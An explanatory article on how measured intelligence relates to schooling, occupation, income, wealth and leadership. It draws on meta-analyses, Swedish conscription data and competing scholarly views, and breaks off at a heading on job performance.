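# Returns to individual human intelligence in income, leadership and influence

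## How intelligence and success are measured, and what a correlation means

Measured intelligence, also called IQ, cognitive ability or general mental ability, is how a person scores relative to others on a broad test of reasoning, verbal, numerical and spatial problems. For about a century, researchers have followed people who took such tests and recorded how long they stayed in school, what work they did, how much they earned, and whether they came to run a company or hold public office. Higher scorers do better on average, but how much better is harder to settle. The returns to intelligence, meaning the extra income, rank or influence that goes with a given rise in score, can look large or negligible depending on the outcome, the sample and the statistic. The question also interests people who debate the risks of AI, some of whom argue that if extra intelligence gives people little power,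 it may give machines little power too.

### Test scores and the general factor

The Wechsler scales have been the most popular intelligence tests for more than half a century, and the current adult edition, the WAIS-5, came out in August 2024. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, describe five kinds of problem in it: reasoning with words, solving spatial puzzles, solving problems of an unfamiliar type, holding information in mind while using it, and working quickly through easy material. Seven of the 20 subtests make up the overall score, the full-scale IQ. These include explaining words, copying a pattern with blocks, and turning digits into symbols at speed.

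The reason for combining scores on such different tasks into one number is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman discovered in 1904. Deary, Cox and Hill report in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021) that John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and found this pattern in every one. Each also contained a common component, the general factor or g, which accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance, sometimes more.

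In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, a general factor accounted for 40% of the differences in scores on four tests taken by volunteers in a large British health study. The correlations between the tests ranged from 0.30 to 0.41. (A correlation, or r, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together on a straight line.) Factor analysis is a way to find a single hidden variable that would reproduce those correlations. It gives each test a loading, which is the test's correlation with that variable. A test of matrix puzzles had a loading of 0.55 and a test of matching symbols to digits had one of 0.63, so the general factor alone would make the two correlate at 0.55 × 0.63, or about 0.34. The 40% is the average of the four squared loadings.

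Nobody knows what produces the pattern. Spearman proposed a mental energy that all tasks draw on. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic, showed how the same correlations could arise without any single underlying ability, and some sociologists trace them to safe and stimulating homes that prepare a child for every kind of test. The cause matters less for predicting careers because, as Deary and colleagues point out, two quite different sets of tests rank people in much the same order.

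Test publishers interpret a person's count of right answers by comparing it with the results of a sample of the population. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes the sample for the new edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale: 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, matched to the United States census on age, sex, ethnicity, education and region, who took the test between February 2023 and January 2024. The publisher sets the average of each age group at 100 and fits the scores to a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread) of 15 points. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. A 75-year-old and a 25-year-old who both score 100 have each matched the average of their own age group, but they have not done equally well on the problems.

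Norms also become outdated. Americans' performance on these tests rose by about 3 points per decade for about a century (the Flynn effect), although in two comparisons of the WAIS-5 with older tests, the recent rise was only 1.2 points per decade. Scores based on old norms are therefore too high. This has little effect on studies of success that follow a single generation through life, because everyone in them took the same test at about the same time.

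Norming produces a ranking. IQ points have no true zero, unlike inches or litres, so a score of 100 is not twice a score of 50. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, warns that a person who scores 130 is not 30% smarter than one who scores 100. The first is in the top 2% and the second is in the middle. A step from 100 to 103 is also not the same as one from 133 to 136. Haier nevertheless classes the scores as an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, while *A Misuse of IQ Scores* treats them as ordinal at best, meaning that they give only an order. Haier's own example of unequal steps fits the ordinal view better. "Three SDs above the mean" therefore describes how rare a score is, roughly one person in 740, but not how much more such a person can do. There is also little data at that level, since one would expect only about three of 2,020 people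 to score above 145.

### What counts as success

Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, pooled studies that tested people when young and recorded their education, occupation or income at least three years later. Education is measured as years of full-time schooling or the highest level completed. Occupation is measured on a scale of status or prestige that ranks all jobs from least to most desirable. Income is a person's own salary or total money income. Where possible it is converted to a logarithm, so that a 10% rise counts the same at every income level and a few very large incomes do not dominate the results.

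Most such studies rely on what people report about themselves. When interviewers repeated the questions a few months later, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.89 for schooling, 0.88 for occupation and 0.83 for income. Tax records avoid misreporting, and Strenze treats them as free of error, but one year's income can still differ from a person's normal earning power because of chance events such as a bonus, an illness or a baby. A trainee doctor of 26 may also earn less than a plumber of the same age. Lifetime income averages out most of this variation, but measuring it takes decades of records.

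In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues used Swedish tax data to calculate how far each person's yearly income was above or below that of people with similar age, education, sector and municipality, then averaged the gap over the available years. This "earnings score" is steadier than a single year's figure, but it deliberately excludes any income gained by getting a degree or entering a better-paid sector, which may be a good part of intelligence's effect on income.

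Wealth is even noisier, because it also depends on inheritance, house prices and saving habits. Debts can make it negative, which rules out a plain logarithm. Leading posts raise a different problem, because a person either holds one or does not, and very few do. Suppose that one person in a thousand holds a certain office and that the holders average one SD above the population in measured intelligence. The correlation between holding the office and the test score is then only about 0.03. Because the correlation can be this small even for a markedly selected group, studies of elites usually compare averages instead.

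### Correlation, error and restricted range

When both measures are in SD units, r is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the data. With r = 0.4, people who score one SD higher in measured intelligence have incomes 0.4 SD higher on average. The square of r gives the share of variance (the SD squared) that the test score accounts for, which here is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Because the other 84% remains, the SD of income among people with identical scores would still be 0.92 times that of the whole population. Strenze uses Jacob Cohen's conventional labels, under which a correlation is small below 0.30, medium up to 0.50 and large beyond that. According to Strenze, the average correlation in reviews of social psychology is 0.21.

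Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. A measure's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself, and the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Strenze uses a reliability of 0.83 for both intelligence tests and self-reported income, so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear in the data as 0.25. The newest tests are more reliable (the full-scale IQ of the WAIS-5 has a retest correlation of 0.93 over about a month), but many long-running surveys used shorter and older ones. Repeating an interview after a few months detects memory errors but misses most of the luck in a year's income. If half the variance in yearly income were temporary luck, a correlation of 0.40 between intelligence and lasting income would appear as 0.28 in yearly income, even with perfect records.

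A correlation corrected for measurement error estimates how strongly the underlying traits are related. For an employer who has only the test score, the uncorrected correlation describes how well that score predicts measured success.

Range restriction also changes a correlation, usually downwards, when the people in a study differ less from one another than the whole population does. If a firm hires only from the top tenth of test scorers, its employees are so alike in measured intelligence that most of the differences in their pay must have other sources. A correlation of 0.50 in the population would fall to about 0.23 inside the firm. Strenze therefore left out samples of college students, of one organisation's staff and of single occupations, along with a well-known 1947 study by Terman and Oden of gifted children, which included only those with IQs over 135. We should expect a weak correlation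 among professors or executives even if intelligence helped them greatly in reaching those positions.

### From a correlation to the average of a group

Studies of the rich and powerful often give the average score of a group, and readers tend to ask why it is not higher. A short derivation gives the answer. Let x be a person's success and y the same person's measured intelligence, both in SDs from the mean and both normally distributed. If their correlation is r, one can write

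y = r·x + e

where e stands for everything in y that is unrelated to x, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r². The variance of y is then r² + (1 − r²) = 1, as it should be, and the correlation of x with y is r. Since e averages zero at every level of success, people who stand z SDs above the mean on success average r times z on intelligence. The same holds for a group whose average success is z.

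On a scale that makes income roughly normal, the top 1% of earners start about 2.33 standard deviations (SDs) above the mean and average about 2.67. If income and intelligence correlate at 0.4, the expected intelligence of this group is 0.4 × 2.67, or 1.07 SDs above the mean, an IQ of 116. Their average would be 140 only if the correlation were perfect. Individual scores within the group would vary almost as widely as in the whole population, and roughly one top earner in eight would score below 100.

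The rule also works in the other direction. The top 1% of scorers average 2.67 SDs above the mean on the test and so 1.07 SDs above it in income, which is higher than about 86% of people but far from the top. People whose intelligence is 1.07 SDs above the mean average only 0.43 SD above the mean in income, well below the top 1% of earners. In both directions, a group selected on one measure is on average closer to the mean on the other, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

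| Correlation (r) | Share of variance (r²) | Average IQ of the top 1% of earners | Chance that a person with an IQ of 130 is among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 108 | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 116 | 4.8% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 124 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how two people can draw opposite lessons from one correlation. At r = 0.4, intelligence accounts for 16% of the variance, and about 95% of people with an IQ of 130 are not in the top 1% of earners in the year of measurement. Yet their chance of being there is nearly one in 20, against one in 180 for people with an IQ of 100, which makes them almost nine times as likely to be in that group.

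All of this assumes that the relation is a straight line all the way to the ends of both scales. If measured intelligence stops rising among the highest earners, as some data suggest, the rule overestimates theirs.

### The Swedish enlistment test

Much of the best evidence on elites comes from Sweden, where for decades nearly every young man took a two-day military examination at 18 or 19. Dal Bó and colleagues use the records of men born between 1951 and 1980, about 90% of whom enlisted. The examination covered health, fitness and mental ability. The men had reason to try because better results led to more rewarding placements, and most took the test before any university study could affect their scores. Women did not take it, so these records provide evidence only about men.

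The cognitive part is a written test of problem solving, induction, and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical understanding. Each man receives a score from 1 to 9. The middle 20% receive a 5, the next 17% a 6, the next 12% a 7, the next 7% an 8 and the top 4% a 9, and the shares below the middle mirror those above it. Each score except 1 and 9 spans half an SD. A 9 covers everyone more than 1.75 SDs above the mean, an IQ of about 126 or more, so the scale cannot distinguish bright men from the most exceptional. The Swedish Defence University (2026) has since developed a new version with six subtests, which also centres on the general factor.

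Men who score 5 or more on the cognitive test, about 60% of the total, go on to an interview with a trained psychologist, who gives them a leadership score, also from 1 to 9. The psychologist looks for social maturity, psychological energy, intensity and emotional stability. The interview manual is secret, but the psychologist is known to have the man's cognitive result beforehand, along with his school grades, physical results and answers to 70 or 80 questions about friends, family and hobbies.

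That design makes the two scores harder to compare. Dal Bó and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between them. Because the bottom 40% on the cognitive test have no leadership score, range restriction must have lowered this figure. If the same linear relationship held below a cognitive score of 5, the correlation among all men would be nearer 0.5. The psychologist knew the test result, which may have raised the correlation by pulling the leadership score towards the cognitive one. An "average" leadership score is also an average only among men in the middle of the cognitive range or above it.

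## Three views of what intelligence brings its owner

Researchers who accept the same correlations still disagree about what they mean. Some hold that measured intelligence is the most widely useful asset a person can have. Others consider it one of several assets, and seldom the decisive one. A third group thinks it helps only up to a point, which in the best-known version of this view is an IQ of about 120.

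### The most widely useful asset

Linda Gottfredson, an American sociologist, studied jobs instead of workers to find out whether better jobs demand more thought. She started from an objection common in her field in the 1970s, that intelligence helps people get good jobs but not do them well. On this view, employers might like clever staff simply for the status they bring. *g, Jobs, and Life* (Gottfredson, 2001) describes a factor analysis of the demands of most occupations in the American economy around 1970. The largest of the ten factors was the complexity of the work.

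Gottfredson reports in *g Theory* that compiling information had a loading of 0.90 on that factor and analysing it 0.83, while remembering information had only 0.40. Self-direction had a loading of 0.88, and repetitive work had a negative one. Jobs therefore differ mainly in how much reasoning they require, much as people differ mainly in how well they reason. Gottfredson suggests that the rankings of jobs and people developed together, because groups give harder tasks to quicker people and these sets of tasks become established as occupations such as accountant and clerk.

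Her second argument concerns accumulation. A single decision depends mostly on mood, luck or special knowledge, and intelligence adds only a little. But these other influences change from one decision to the next while intelligence stays the same, so over a lifetime they tend to cancel out. Suppose that success at each task correlates at 0.1 with intelligence and that everything else is fresh luck each time. The correlation between intelligence and total success over n tasks is then

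r = 0.1√n / √(0.01n + 0.99)

which gives 0.30 for ten tasks, 0.71 for 100 and 0.95 for 1,000.

The correlation in real careers is far below 0.95, and Gottfredson says only that getting ahead is a moderately good test of intelligence. The formula assumes that intelligence is the only factor that carries over from one task to the next, but persistence and a rich family carry over too. If a second lasting factor, unrelated to intelligence, had twice the effect of intelligence on every task, the correlation could never rise above 0.45, however many tasks there were. Much of the disagreement between the first two camps is about how many such factors exist and how strong they are.

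Gottfredson's main illustration is Project 100,000, under which the American military began in 1966 to admit men whose test scores, equivalent to IQs of about 80 to 85, would normally have kept them out. In the early years 94.6% of them completed basic training, compared with 97.5% of a comparison group, and some analysts concluded that they did almost as well. But each later stage removed more of them. After 18 months fewer than half were still in service, compared with 72.8% of the others. The comparison groups were mixed, and the case concerns men near the bottom of the IQ range. It shows how small handicaps compound, but it is weaker evidence that someone with an IQ of 140 has a growing advantage over someone with an IQ of 125.

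In *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, psychologists who pooled studies of hiring methods, report that intelligence predicts job performance better than any other ability or trait, and better than experience. In a passage that Econlib (2013) quotes, they explain that intelligence improves performance mainly by helping people learn. Brighter people learn more of what a job requires and learn it faster, and people who know more about their job do it better. Even simple jobs, they say, take more knowledge than outsiders realise.

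If intelligence improves performance by helping people learn their jobs, it should matter most where there is most to learn. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reports that intelligence correlates with job performance at 0.58 for managers and professionals and 0.23 for unskilled workers, after corrections for range restriction and for error in the performance ratings. Output also varies more in complex jobs, with a standard deviation (SD) of 48% of the average among managers and professionals and 19% in unskilled and semi-skilled work. Multiplying the correlation by the SD of output suggests that one extra SD of intelligence adds about 28% to a manager's output and about 4% to an unskilled worker's. The worker may not be paid more, however, because an employer has to notice the extra output and have a reason to pay for it.

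In *The Bell Curve* (1994), the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray extended the argument from individual careers to whole societies. The book is notorious for its treatment of race, but its thesis about sorting by intelligence does not depend on that. In 1900, they argued, most very bright Americans worked on farms, in shops and in kitchens, because few people of any ability went to college. By mid-century the leading universities had begun to select by test score. The average Harvard freshman of 1952 would have been in the bottom tenth of the class that entered in 1960. The professions that need high ability also grew, and employers paid more for it. Herrnstein and Murray expected a "cognitive elite" to form, whose members would study, work and live together and marry one another. They also thought intelligence was substantially heritable, so they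 expected that people would find it harder to leave the class they were born into as opportunity became more equal.

### One asset among several

Among Americans of the same race and sex, age, schooling, experience and parental background leave between two-thirds and four-fifths of the variance in (log) wages unexplained. Many economists assumed that unmeasured skill, especially mental skill, explained the rest. *The Determinants of Earnings* (Samuel Bowles, Herbert Gintis and Melissa Osborne, 2000) collected 57 estimates of how much more of the variance is explained when a test score is added to the equation. The average increase was one percentage point.

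They also found that holding test scores constant reduced the estimated payoff to a year of schooling by only 18% on average. Most of what employers reward in educated workers is therefore something the tests don't measure. Among people with equal schooling and similar backgrounds, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the test had wages 7% or 8% higher, roughly the value of another year of school.

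Bowles and colleagues warn against reading too much into these figures. Clever children stay at school longer, so an equation that includes schooling counts part of the effect of intelligence as an effect of schooling. The same problem weakens their reply to the sorting thesis. They found no general rise in the payoff to test scores from the late 1950s to the early 1990s, but the sorting Herrnstein and Murray describe works largely through college admission, which the equations hold constant.

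One possible reason profit-seeking employers pay for traits other than skill is that economies are always changing. Bowles and colleagues simulated a grid on which a few locations pay well and some of these move each period. Agents who search longer earn more, although they are no more productive than others at the same location. This kind of enterprise need not accompany technical skill, though Bowles and colleagues allow that intelligence may help people spot such opportunities.

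Their other answer is that a contract can fix hours but not effort. Let z be what a worker's future is worth after dismissal, u the satisfaction the job gives in each period, ρ the rate at which the worker discounts the future, and τ the chance of dismissal, which falls as effort rises. The job is then worth

v = z + (u − ρz) / (ρ + τ)

Suppose the surplus u − ρz is 10 and the chance of dismissal is 5% a period. A patient worker who discounts the future at 5% a period would lose 100 by being sacked, while an impatient one who discounts it at 20% would lose only 40. The patient worker therefore tries harder at the same wage, and firms can profitably pay more to hire such people. In *Incentive-Enhancing Preferences*, Bowles, Gintis and Osborne (2001) apply the title phrase to any trait that lets an employer obtain effort more cheaply, such as patience or a belief that one's own actions make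 a difference.

Bowles and colleagues cite an American survey of 3,000 employers that is consistent with this view. On average, employers rated the importance of attitude in hiring at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for years of schooling and 2.5 for their own tests. But the employers were answering about production and other non-supervisory workers, for whom Gottfredson would also expect intelligence to matter less.

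The economist James Heckman reached a similar view by studying the GED, a certificate that American high school dropouts can earn by passing a test of academic skills. GED holders score much better on tests than other dropouts but earn barely more, and perhaps 10% less than their scores and other characteristics would predict. Heckman and his co-workers attribute the shortfall to a lack of noncognitive abilities such as persistence, emotional stability and sociability, because many holders also had records of delinquency and other trouble. He also argues that skills build on one another. A child who can sit still and concentrate gets more from each later year of teaching, so early differences widen.

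Sociologists call the general pattern cumulative advantage. Robert Merton described it in 1968 among scientists, where well-known researchers receive more credit than obscure ones for similar work, and the credit brings the money and colleagues needed for the next success. Luck can start the process as easily as talent. If two graduates have equal ability, but one happens to land a first job that pays 5% more and leads to raises of 4% a year instead of 3%, that graduate will earn 40% more than the other after 30 years. Family money can have the same effect by covering an unpaid internship or a failed business.

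On this account, a successful person's high score may be real but explain little of their success. The economist Casey Mulligan, in a study that Bowles and colleagues cite, found that more than two-fifths of the link between parents' and children's economic success remained after he accounted for schooling, school quality and test scores. Gottfredson's argument uses the same arithmetic of compounding, but she thinks that luck evens out over a career, while Merton's followers think that a lucky start changes the odds of everything after it.

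### Help up to a point

The figure of 120 comes from research on creativity, not income. In 1962 the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Philip Jackson compared two groups of pupils at a private school in Chicago. One group had an average IQ of 150. The other averaged 127 but excelled at tests of creative thinking, such as listing many uses for an ordinary object. The two groups did equally well in their schoolwork. E. Paul Torrance, who made similar comparisons elsewhere, proposed that intelligence and creativity rise together only up to an IQ of about 120. The Chicago study could not establish such a threshold, because nearly all its pupils were bright and Getzels and Jackson had left out those who excelled on both measures.

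The journalist Malcolm Gladwell brought the idea to a mass audience in *Outliers* (2008) and widened it from creativity tests to success in life. He compared intelligence to height in basketball. A short man has almost no chance of playing professionally, but among men who are tall enough, other qualities decide who is best. Gladwell argued that a scientist likewise needs to be clever enough, but that an IQ of 180 gives no better chance of a Nobel Prize than one of 130. Above that threshold, he thought, practice, timing and the social ease that children learn in well-off families separate people, which is close to the sociologists' position.

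The best theoretical case for a threshold treats intelligence as a possible bottleneck. If an achievement needs both intelligence and, say, persistence, the scarcer of the two sets the limit, and more of the other adds nothing. But people differ in persistence. At an IQ of 110, intelligence may be the bottleneck for most people, at 130 for fewer, and at 150 for fewer still. Across a population, the average benefit of additional intelligence therefore declines gradually, even if the bottleneck is strict for each person. A sharp break at 120 would require persistence to become the limit for everyone at nearly the same IQ.

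People who say that intelligence stops mattering may mean any of three things:

| Claim | What happens to average success as scores rise | What it implies for a very bright person |
|---|---|---|
| Returns shrink | It keeps rising, but by less with each step | More intelligence still helps a little |
| Returns stop | It reaches a plateau and stays level | More intelligence makes no difference |
| Returns turn negative | It peaks and then falls (a single-peaked relation) | Slightly less intelligence would be better |

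Evidence for one of these views is often quoted in support of another. The claim that returns shrink is the hardest to assess because it depends on the units. If every 15 points of IQ raised pay by 10%, a salary of $40,000 at an IQ of 100 would become $44,000 at 115 and $48,400 at 130. The returns would be constant in percentage terms but would grow in dollars. It is also unclear whether IQ points mark equal steps in intelligence. Stretching the top of the scale would make the same curve look flatter, though it could not turn a rise into a plateau or a fall.

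To show that returns to intelligence plateau, a researcher has to find that average success stops rising with test scores. A weak correlation among bright people is not enough, because looking only at a narrow range of scores can itself weaken the correlation.

### Where the views part

Researchers disagree less about the size of the link between intelligence and earnings than the rhetoric suggests. Gottfredson quotes correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. In the studies that Bowles and colleagues collected, one SD of intelligence directly raises earnings by an average of 0.15 SD, which excludes any effect through schooling. If one SD of intelligence also brings about half an SD of extra schooling, and one SD of schooling raises earnings by 0.22 SD (the average in the same collection), the indirect effect is 0.11 and the total is 0.26, within Gottfredson's range. The remaining question is whether to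 credit the extra schooling to intelligence or to the school, the family and the certificate.

A deeper disagreement is over why people with high test scores succeed. Gottfredson, like Herrnstein and Murray, takes the scores to reflect a lasting and largely inherited ability that produces success. Many sociologists suspect that a comfortable home produces both the high scores and the successful careers. Comparing siblings, who share a home but differ in intelligence, can distinguish between these explanations better than any correlation across families.

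The three views also differ on how much other traits matter and whether the returns to intelligence level off. For Schmidt and Hunter, no other trait matters as much across so many jobs, so adding a personality test to an intelligence test should improve predictions only modestly. Heckman's argument implies that noncognitive ability matters more in some jobs and for some kinds of people. Gottfredson's reasoning gives no reason to expect a plateau at the top of the scale as long as the work keeps getting more complex. Gladwell expects one at an IQ of about 120. Cumulative advantage could also produce one among the very rich, if the largest fortunes depend mainly on luck that compounds.

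Those who see large returns to intelligence concede the most about leadership. Gottfredson finds that intelligence helps less with showing leadership and impressing superiors than with technical work, because leading and impressing people depend on their reactions. Bowles and colleagues add that employers may pay supervisors for looks, manner or credentials that make subordinates accept their authority. In the psychologist Dean Simonton's model, a leader whose intelligence is too far above the group's loses influence over it.

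## How strongly intelligence predicts schooling, occupation, income and wealth

The fullest set of estimates comes from Strenze's meta-analysis, first published in 2007, which pools 49 datasets linking measured intelligence to later success. Of these, 36 are American and six are British, and no other country has more than two. The results therefore describe rich, mostly English-speaking countries, especially the United States.

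### The pooled correlations

Strenze wanted studies that tested people before their careers began, because a demanding job might raise the scores of people tested in mid-career. A study qualified only if most of its members were under 25 when they took the test and at least 20 when researchers recorded their success. Some surveys had returned to the same people as many as 20 times, so Strenze averaged the results from each sample and counted it once. Any sample of more than 7,000 people was counted as 7,000 to keep a few huge surveys from dominating the results.

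Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation between intelligence and education from 0.48 to 0.56. The correction divides the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, 0.83 for the intelligence test and 0.89 for reported schooling.

Across all the studies, intelligence has a corrected correlation of 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupation and 0.20 with income. Strenze puts more trust in studies that tested people before age 19 and recorded their success after 29, when most have settled into a career. In those studies the correlations are 0.56, 0.45 and 0.23, which are large, medium and small by Cohen's labels. The income correlation varies the most between studies relative to its size. Even among the better studies, the true correlation with income seems to range from about 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the setting.

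The table uses figures from the better studies to estimate outcomes for people with an IQ of 115, which is one SD above the mean and higher than 84% of the population. The estimates assume straight-line relations and normal distributions.

| Outcome | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation | Average position of people with an IQ of 115 | Share of them above the population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
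| Education | 0.48 | 0.56 | Higher than 71% of people | 75% |
| Occupation | 0.38 | 0.45 | Higher than 67% of people | 69% |
| Income | 0.19 | 0.23 | Higher than 59% of people | 59% |

If the standard deviation (SD) of schooling is 2.5 years, people with an IQ of 115 spend about 1.4 years longer in education than the average person. The difference in income depends on how unequal incomes are. Suppose a typical income is $50,000 and the SD of log income is 0.8. People with an IQ of 115 would typically earn about $60,000, or 20% more. But the middle two-thirds of them would earn between $28,000 and $131,000, so nobody could guess a particular person's pay from their score.

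### Comparison with parents and school grades

Parents' status predicts schooling almost as well as intelligence does. An index that combines parents' education, occupation and material well-being correlates with their children's eventual education at 0.55, occupation at 0.38 and income at 0.18. School grades correlate with the same three outcomes at 0.53, 0.37 and 0.09.

These averages come from partly different studies, so Strenze also compared intelligence with parental status within samples that had data on both. For occupation, intelligence was the significantly better predictor in seven of 14 samples and parental status in none. For education, intelligence was the better predictor in eight of 15 samples and parental status in three. The two predicted income about equally well, with intelligence better in two of 12 samples and parental status in three. Herrnstein and Murray had suggested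 a much wider gap in favour of intelligence.

Strenze argues from these results that a good home cannot be the whole explanation. If parents' status produced both high scores and success, and intelligence had no effect, the correlation between scores and success would equal the correlation of parental status with scores multiplied by its correlation with success. Since the first of these is less than one, scores would predict success less well than parental status does, but they predict it at least as well. This rules out parental status as Strenze measured it, but not every advantage of a good home, because the index omits such things as the neighbourhood, the number of siblings and whether the parents divorced.

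### Age at testing and age at outcome

Intelligence test scores at ages 3 to 10 correlate at 0.42 with the education people eventually get. The correlation is 0.57 for tests taken at 11 to 15 and 0.61 for tests at 19 to 23. The correlation with occupation also rises with age at testing, from 0.35 to 0.47, while the correlation with income shows no clear pattern. The rise may occur because older test-takers have had more of the schooling and experience that also lead to good jobs, or because genes influence scores more as people grow up and the same genes help in a career. Strenze found that young children's scores have retest correlations much like those of older people, which counts against the explanation that their scores are simply less reliable.

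The age at which researchers record success matters most for income:

| Age when income was recorded | Corrected correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| 20–24 | 0.01 |
| 25–29 | 0.20 |
| 30–34 | 0.27 |
| 35–39 | 0.31 |
| 40–44 | 0.23 |
| 45–49 | 0.24 |

Many of the brightest people are still students in their early twenties, while others their age already earn a full wage. A survey that stops at 25 will therefore show little relationship between intelligence and income. The apparent fall in this correlation after 40 is less certain, because the figures for different ages come from different studies. For occupation, the correlation rises from 0.35 in the early twenties to 0.44 in the late twenties and then stays level.

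Strenze's corrected correlations show no steady trend across outcomes from 1929 to 2003. Like the wage equations that Bowles and colleagues collected, they give little support to Herrnstein and Murray's view that people were being sorted more and more strictly by ability.

### Why the link weakens on the way to income

Intelligence test scores predict schooling partly because schoolwork resembles an intelligence test more closely than most later tasks do, and begins at about the age when people take the tests. American colleges strengthen the link by admitting students partly on the SAT and ACT, entrance exams that correlate strongly with intelligence tests.

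Occupation depends heavily on education, but also on which jobs are nearby, whom a person knows and what kind of work appeals to them. Pay varies widely within an occupation. Lang and Kell add in *General Mental Ability and Specific Abilities* that prestige and pay are only moderately related. Judges, for example, have high standing and a fixed state salary, and some able people accept lower pay for that standing and security. Oil and gas divers earn a great deal in a job most people have never heard of. Short-term luck also affects income more than it affects schooling or occupation.

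No other predictor of income does much better than intelligence. In a 2005 meta-analysis of what predicts salary, Ng, Eby and colleagues found that education was the best predictor, with a correlation of only 0.29. If intelligence raised income only through schooling, its expected correlation with income would be 0.16, the product of its correlation with schooling (0.56) and schooling's correlation with salary (0.29). Strenze's figures of 0.20 to 0.23 are not much higher, so schooling could account for most of the link between intelligence and income.

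*Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* (2025) tracked the occupational status and income of 4,387 Germans who had taken an intelligence test in late childhood, with measurements when they started work, at about 30 and at about 40. Childhood intelligence predicted both outcomes better than family background did, and education predicted them better still. Once the researchers accounted for education, the effects of intelligence and family background almost disappeared. The pattern was much the same at all three ages.

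Germany may be an extreme case because its employers rely on specific vocational and academic certificates. In countries with less specific qualifications, employers depend more on interviews and tests, in which an intelligent applicant without the right certificate can still do well. The German result also holds education constant, so it leaves out whatever intelligence contributes through schooling.

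### Newer estimates for income

Ng and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and salary, from eight studies covering 9,560 people. Many of these people worked for a single organisation or in a single occupation, which would normally lower the correlation. But some of the studies measured intelligence and salary at the same time, so work experience may have raised some of the intelligence scores. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs its own surveys, found a somewhat weaker link.

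Much of the best American evidence comes from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed people who were 14 to 22 in 1979 and took a military aptitude test in 1980. The economist Jay Zagorsky analysed the finances of 7,403 of them in 2004, when they were about 40 to 47. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook figure that reproduces his data, gives a correlation of 0.30 between intelligence and income. According to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), each additional IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, or roughly $3,000 to $9,200 per standard deviation (15 points).

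Intelligence correlates more strongly with permanent income than with one year's income. Among more than 6,000 people in the representative part of the same survey, the correlation with permanent income is 0.36, and each IQ point goes with about 2.5% more income. Over 15 points this compounds to about 45%, more than twice the 20% in the earlier example, because the correlation is higher and incomes in this sample vary more. A correlation of 0.2 with one year's income is therefore consistent with a substantial difference in income over a working life.

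Korous and colleagues (2022) reviewed the fourteen meta-analyses of cognitive ability and socioeconomic status published by then. Edwards and DeYoung (2026), in *More than General Intelligence*, point out that much less is known about the contribution of abilities other than the general factor. They used data on 18,922 people from the 1979 survey and a later survey of Americans born in the early 1980s. From ten subtests they extracted the general factor and three narrower abilities that are statistically independent of it: "tech" (knowledge of machines, tools and electronics), "speed" and "math-verbal".

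Together, the three narrower abilities had 30% to 57% of the importance of the general factor in predicting education, income and occupational status. That sounds like a large addition, but correlations with independent predictors combine through their squares. If the general factor correlates with an outcome at r and the narrower abilities have a fraction k of its importance, all of them together correlate with the outcome at

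R = r√(1 + k²)

If r is 0.30, the total is between 0.31 and 0.35. The narrower abilities matter more for the kind of work people do. Mechanics, metal workers and engineers scored high on tech ability, and lawyers and religious workers scored low. Among men, tech ability separated occupations about 80% as strongly as the general factor did.

Lang and Kell found that the apparent importance of narrower abilities depends on the method of analysis. They had test results from a large national sample of American pupils, along with job prestige and pay 11 years later and income 51 years later. When they attributed all the predictive power that the general factor shares with the narrower abilities to the general factor, it dominated in nearly every comparison. When they divided the shared predictive power among all the predictors, the narrower abilities accounted for most of what the tests explained.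 Which method is appropriate depends on whether the general factor causes the narrower abilities, which nobody has settled.

The newer data also confirm that intelligence predicts income better after the early twenties. Stewart-Williams's *Why Two People with the Same IQ* summarises Edwards and DeYoung's results by age. In the late teens and early twenties, the general factor barely predicts earnings, and in one of the two surveys the relation is briefly negative. The relation strengthens from the mid-twenties, and the general factor soon becomes the strongest cognitive predictor of income.

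### Wealth and financial trouble

Zagorsky also looked at wealth, meaning what people own minus what they owe, and found no strong relation with intelligence. Scientific American's *A Wealth of Smarts Does Not Guarantee Actual Wealth* reports that people with an IQ of about 105 were on average richer than those with an IQ of about 110. The result did not change when Zagorsky controlled for race, education, job status and smoking.

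This is puzzling, since people who earn more can save more. Zagorsky suspected that high scorers save a smaller share of their income, but could not test this with the data. A few fortunes can also dominate an average, so the difference between 105 and 110 may mean little. People who spend longer in education start earning later, some in debt. And allowing for education and job status again hides part of any effect of intelligence. The study is good evidence that intelligence is a poor guide to wealth in early middle age, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference.

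Financial trouble varies irregularly with IQ. Among people with an IQ of 75 or below, 7.7% had borrowed up to the limit on a credit card. The share peaked at 12.1% around an IQ of 90, fell to 5.4% around 115 and then rose again. Zagorsky concluded that people with slightly above-average IQs have the least financial trouble.

People with an IQ above 125 still had less financial trouble than the sample as a whole. About 6% had reached a credit limit, compared with about 9% of the whole sample, and 11% had missed a bill, compared with about 18%. Scientific American also quotes Zagorsky as finding that the chance of missing a payment increases with intelligence. The raw figures don't fit that finding, so it presumably compares people who are alike in income and other respects.

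### The dispute over job performance

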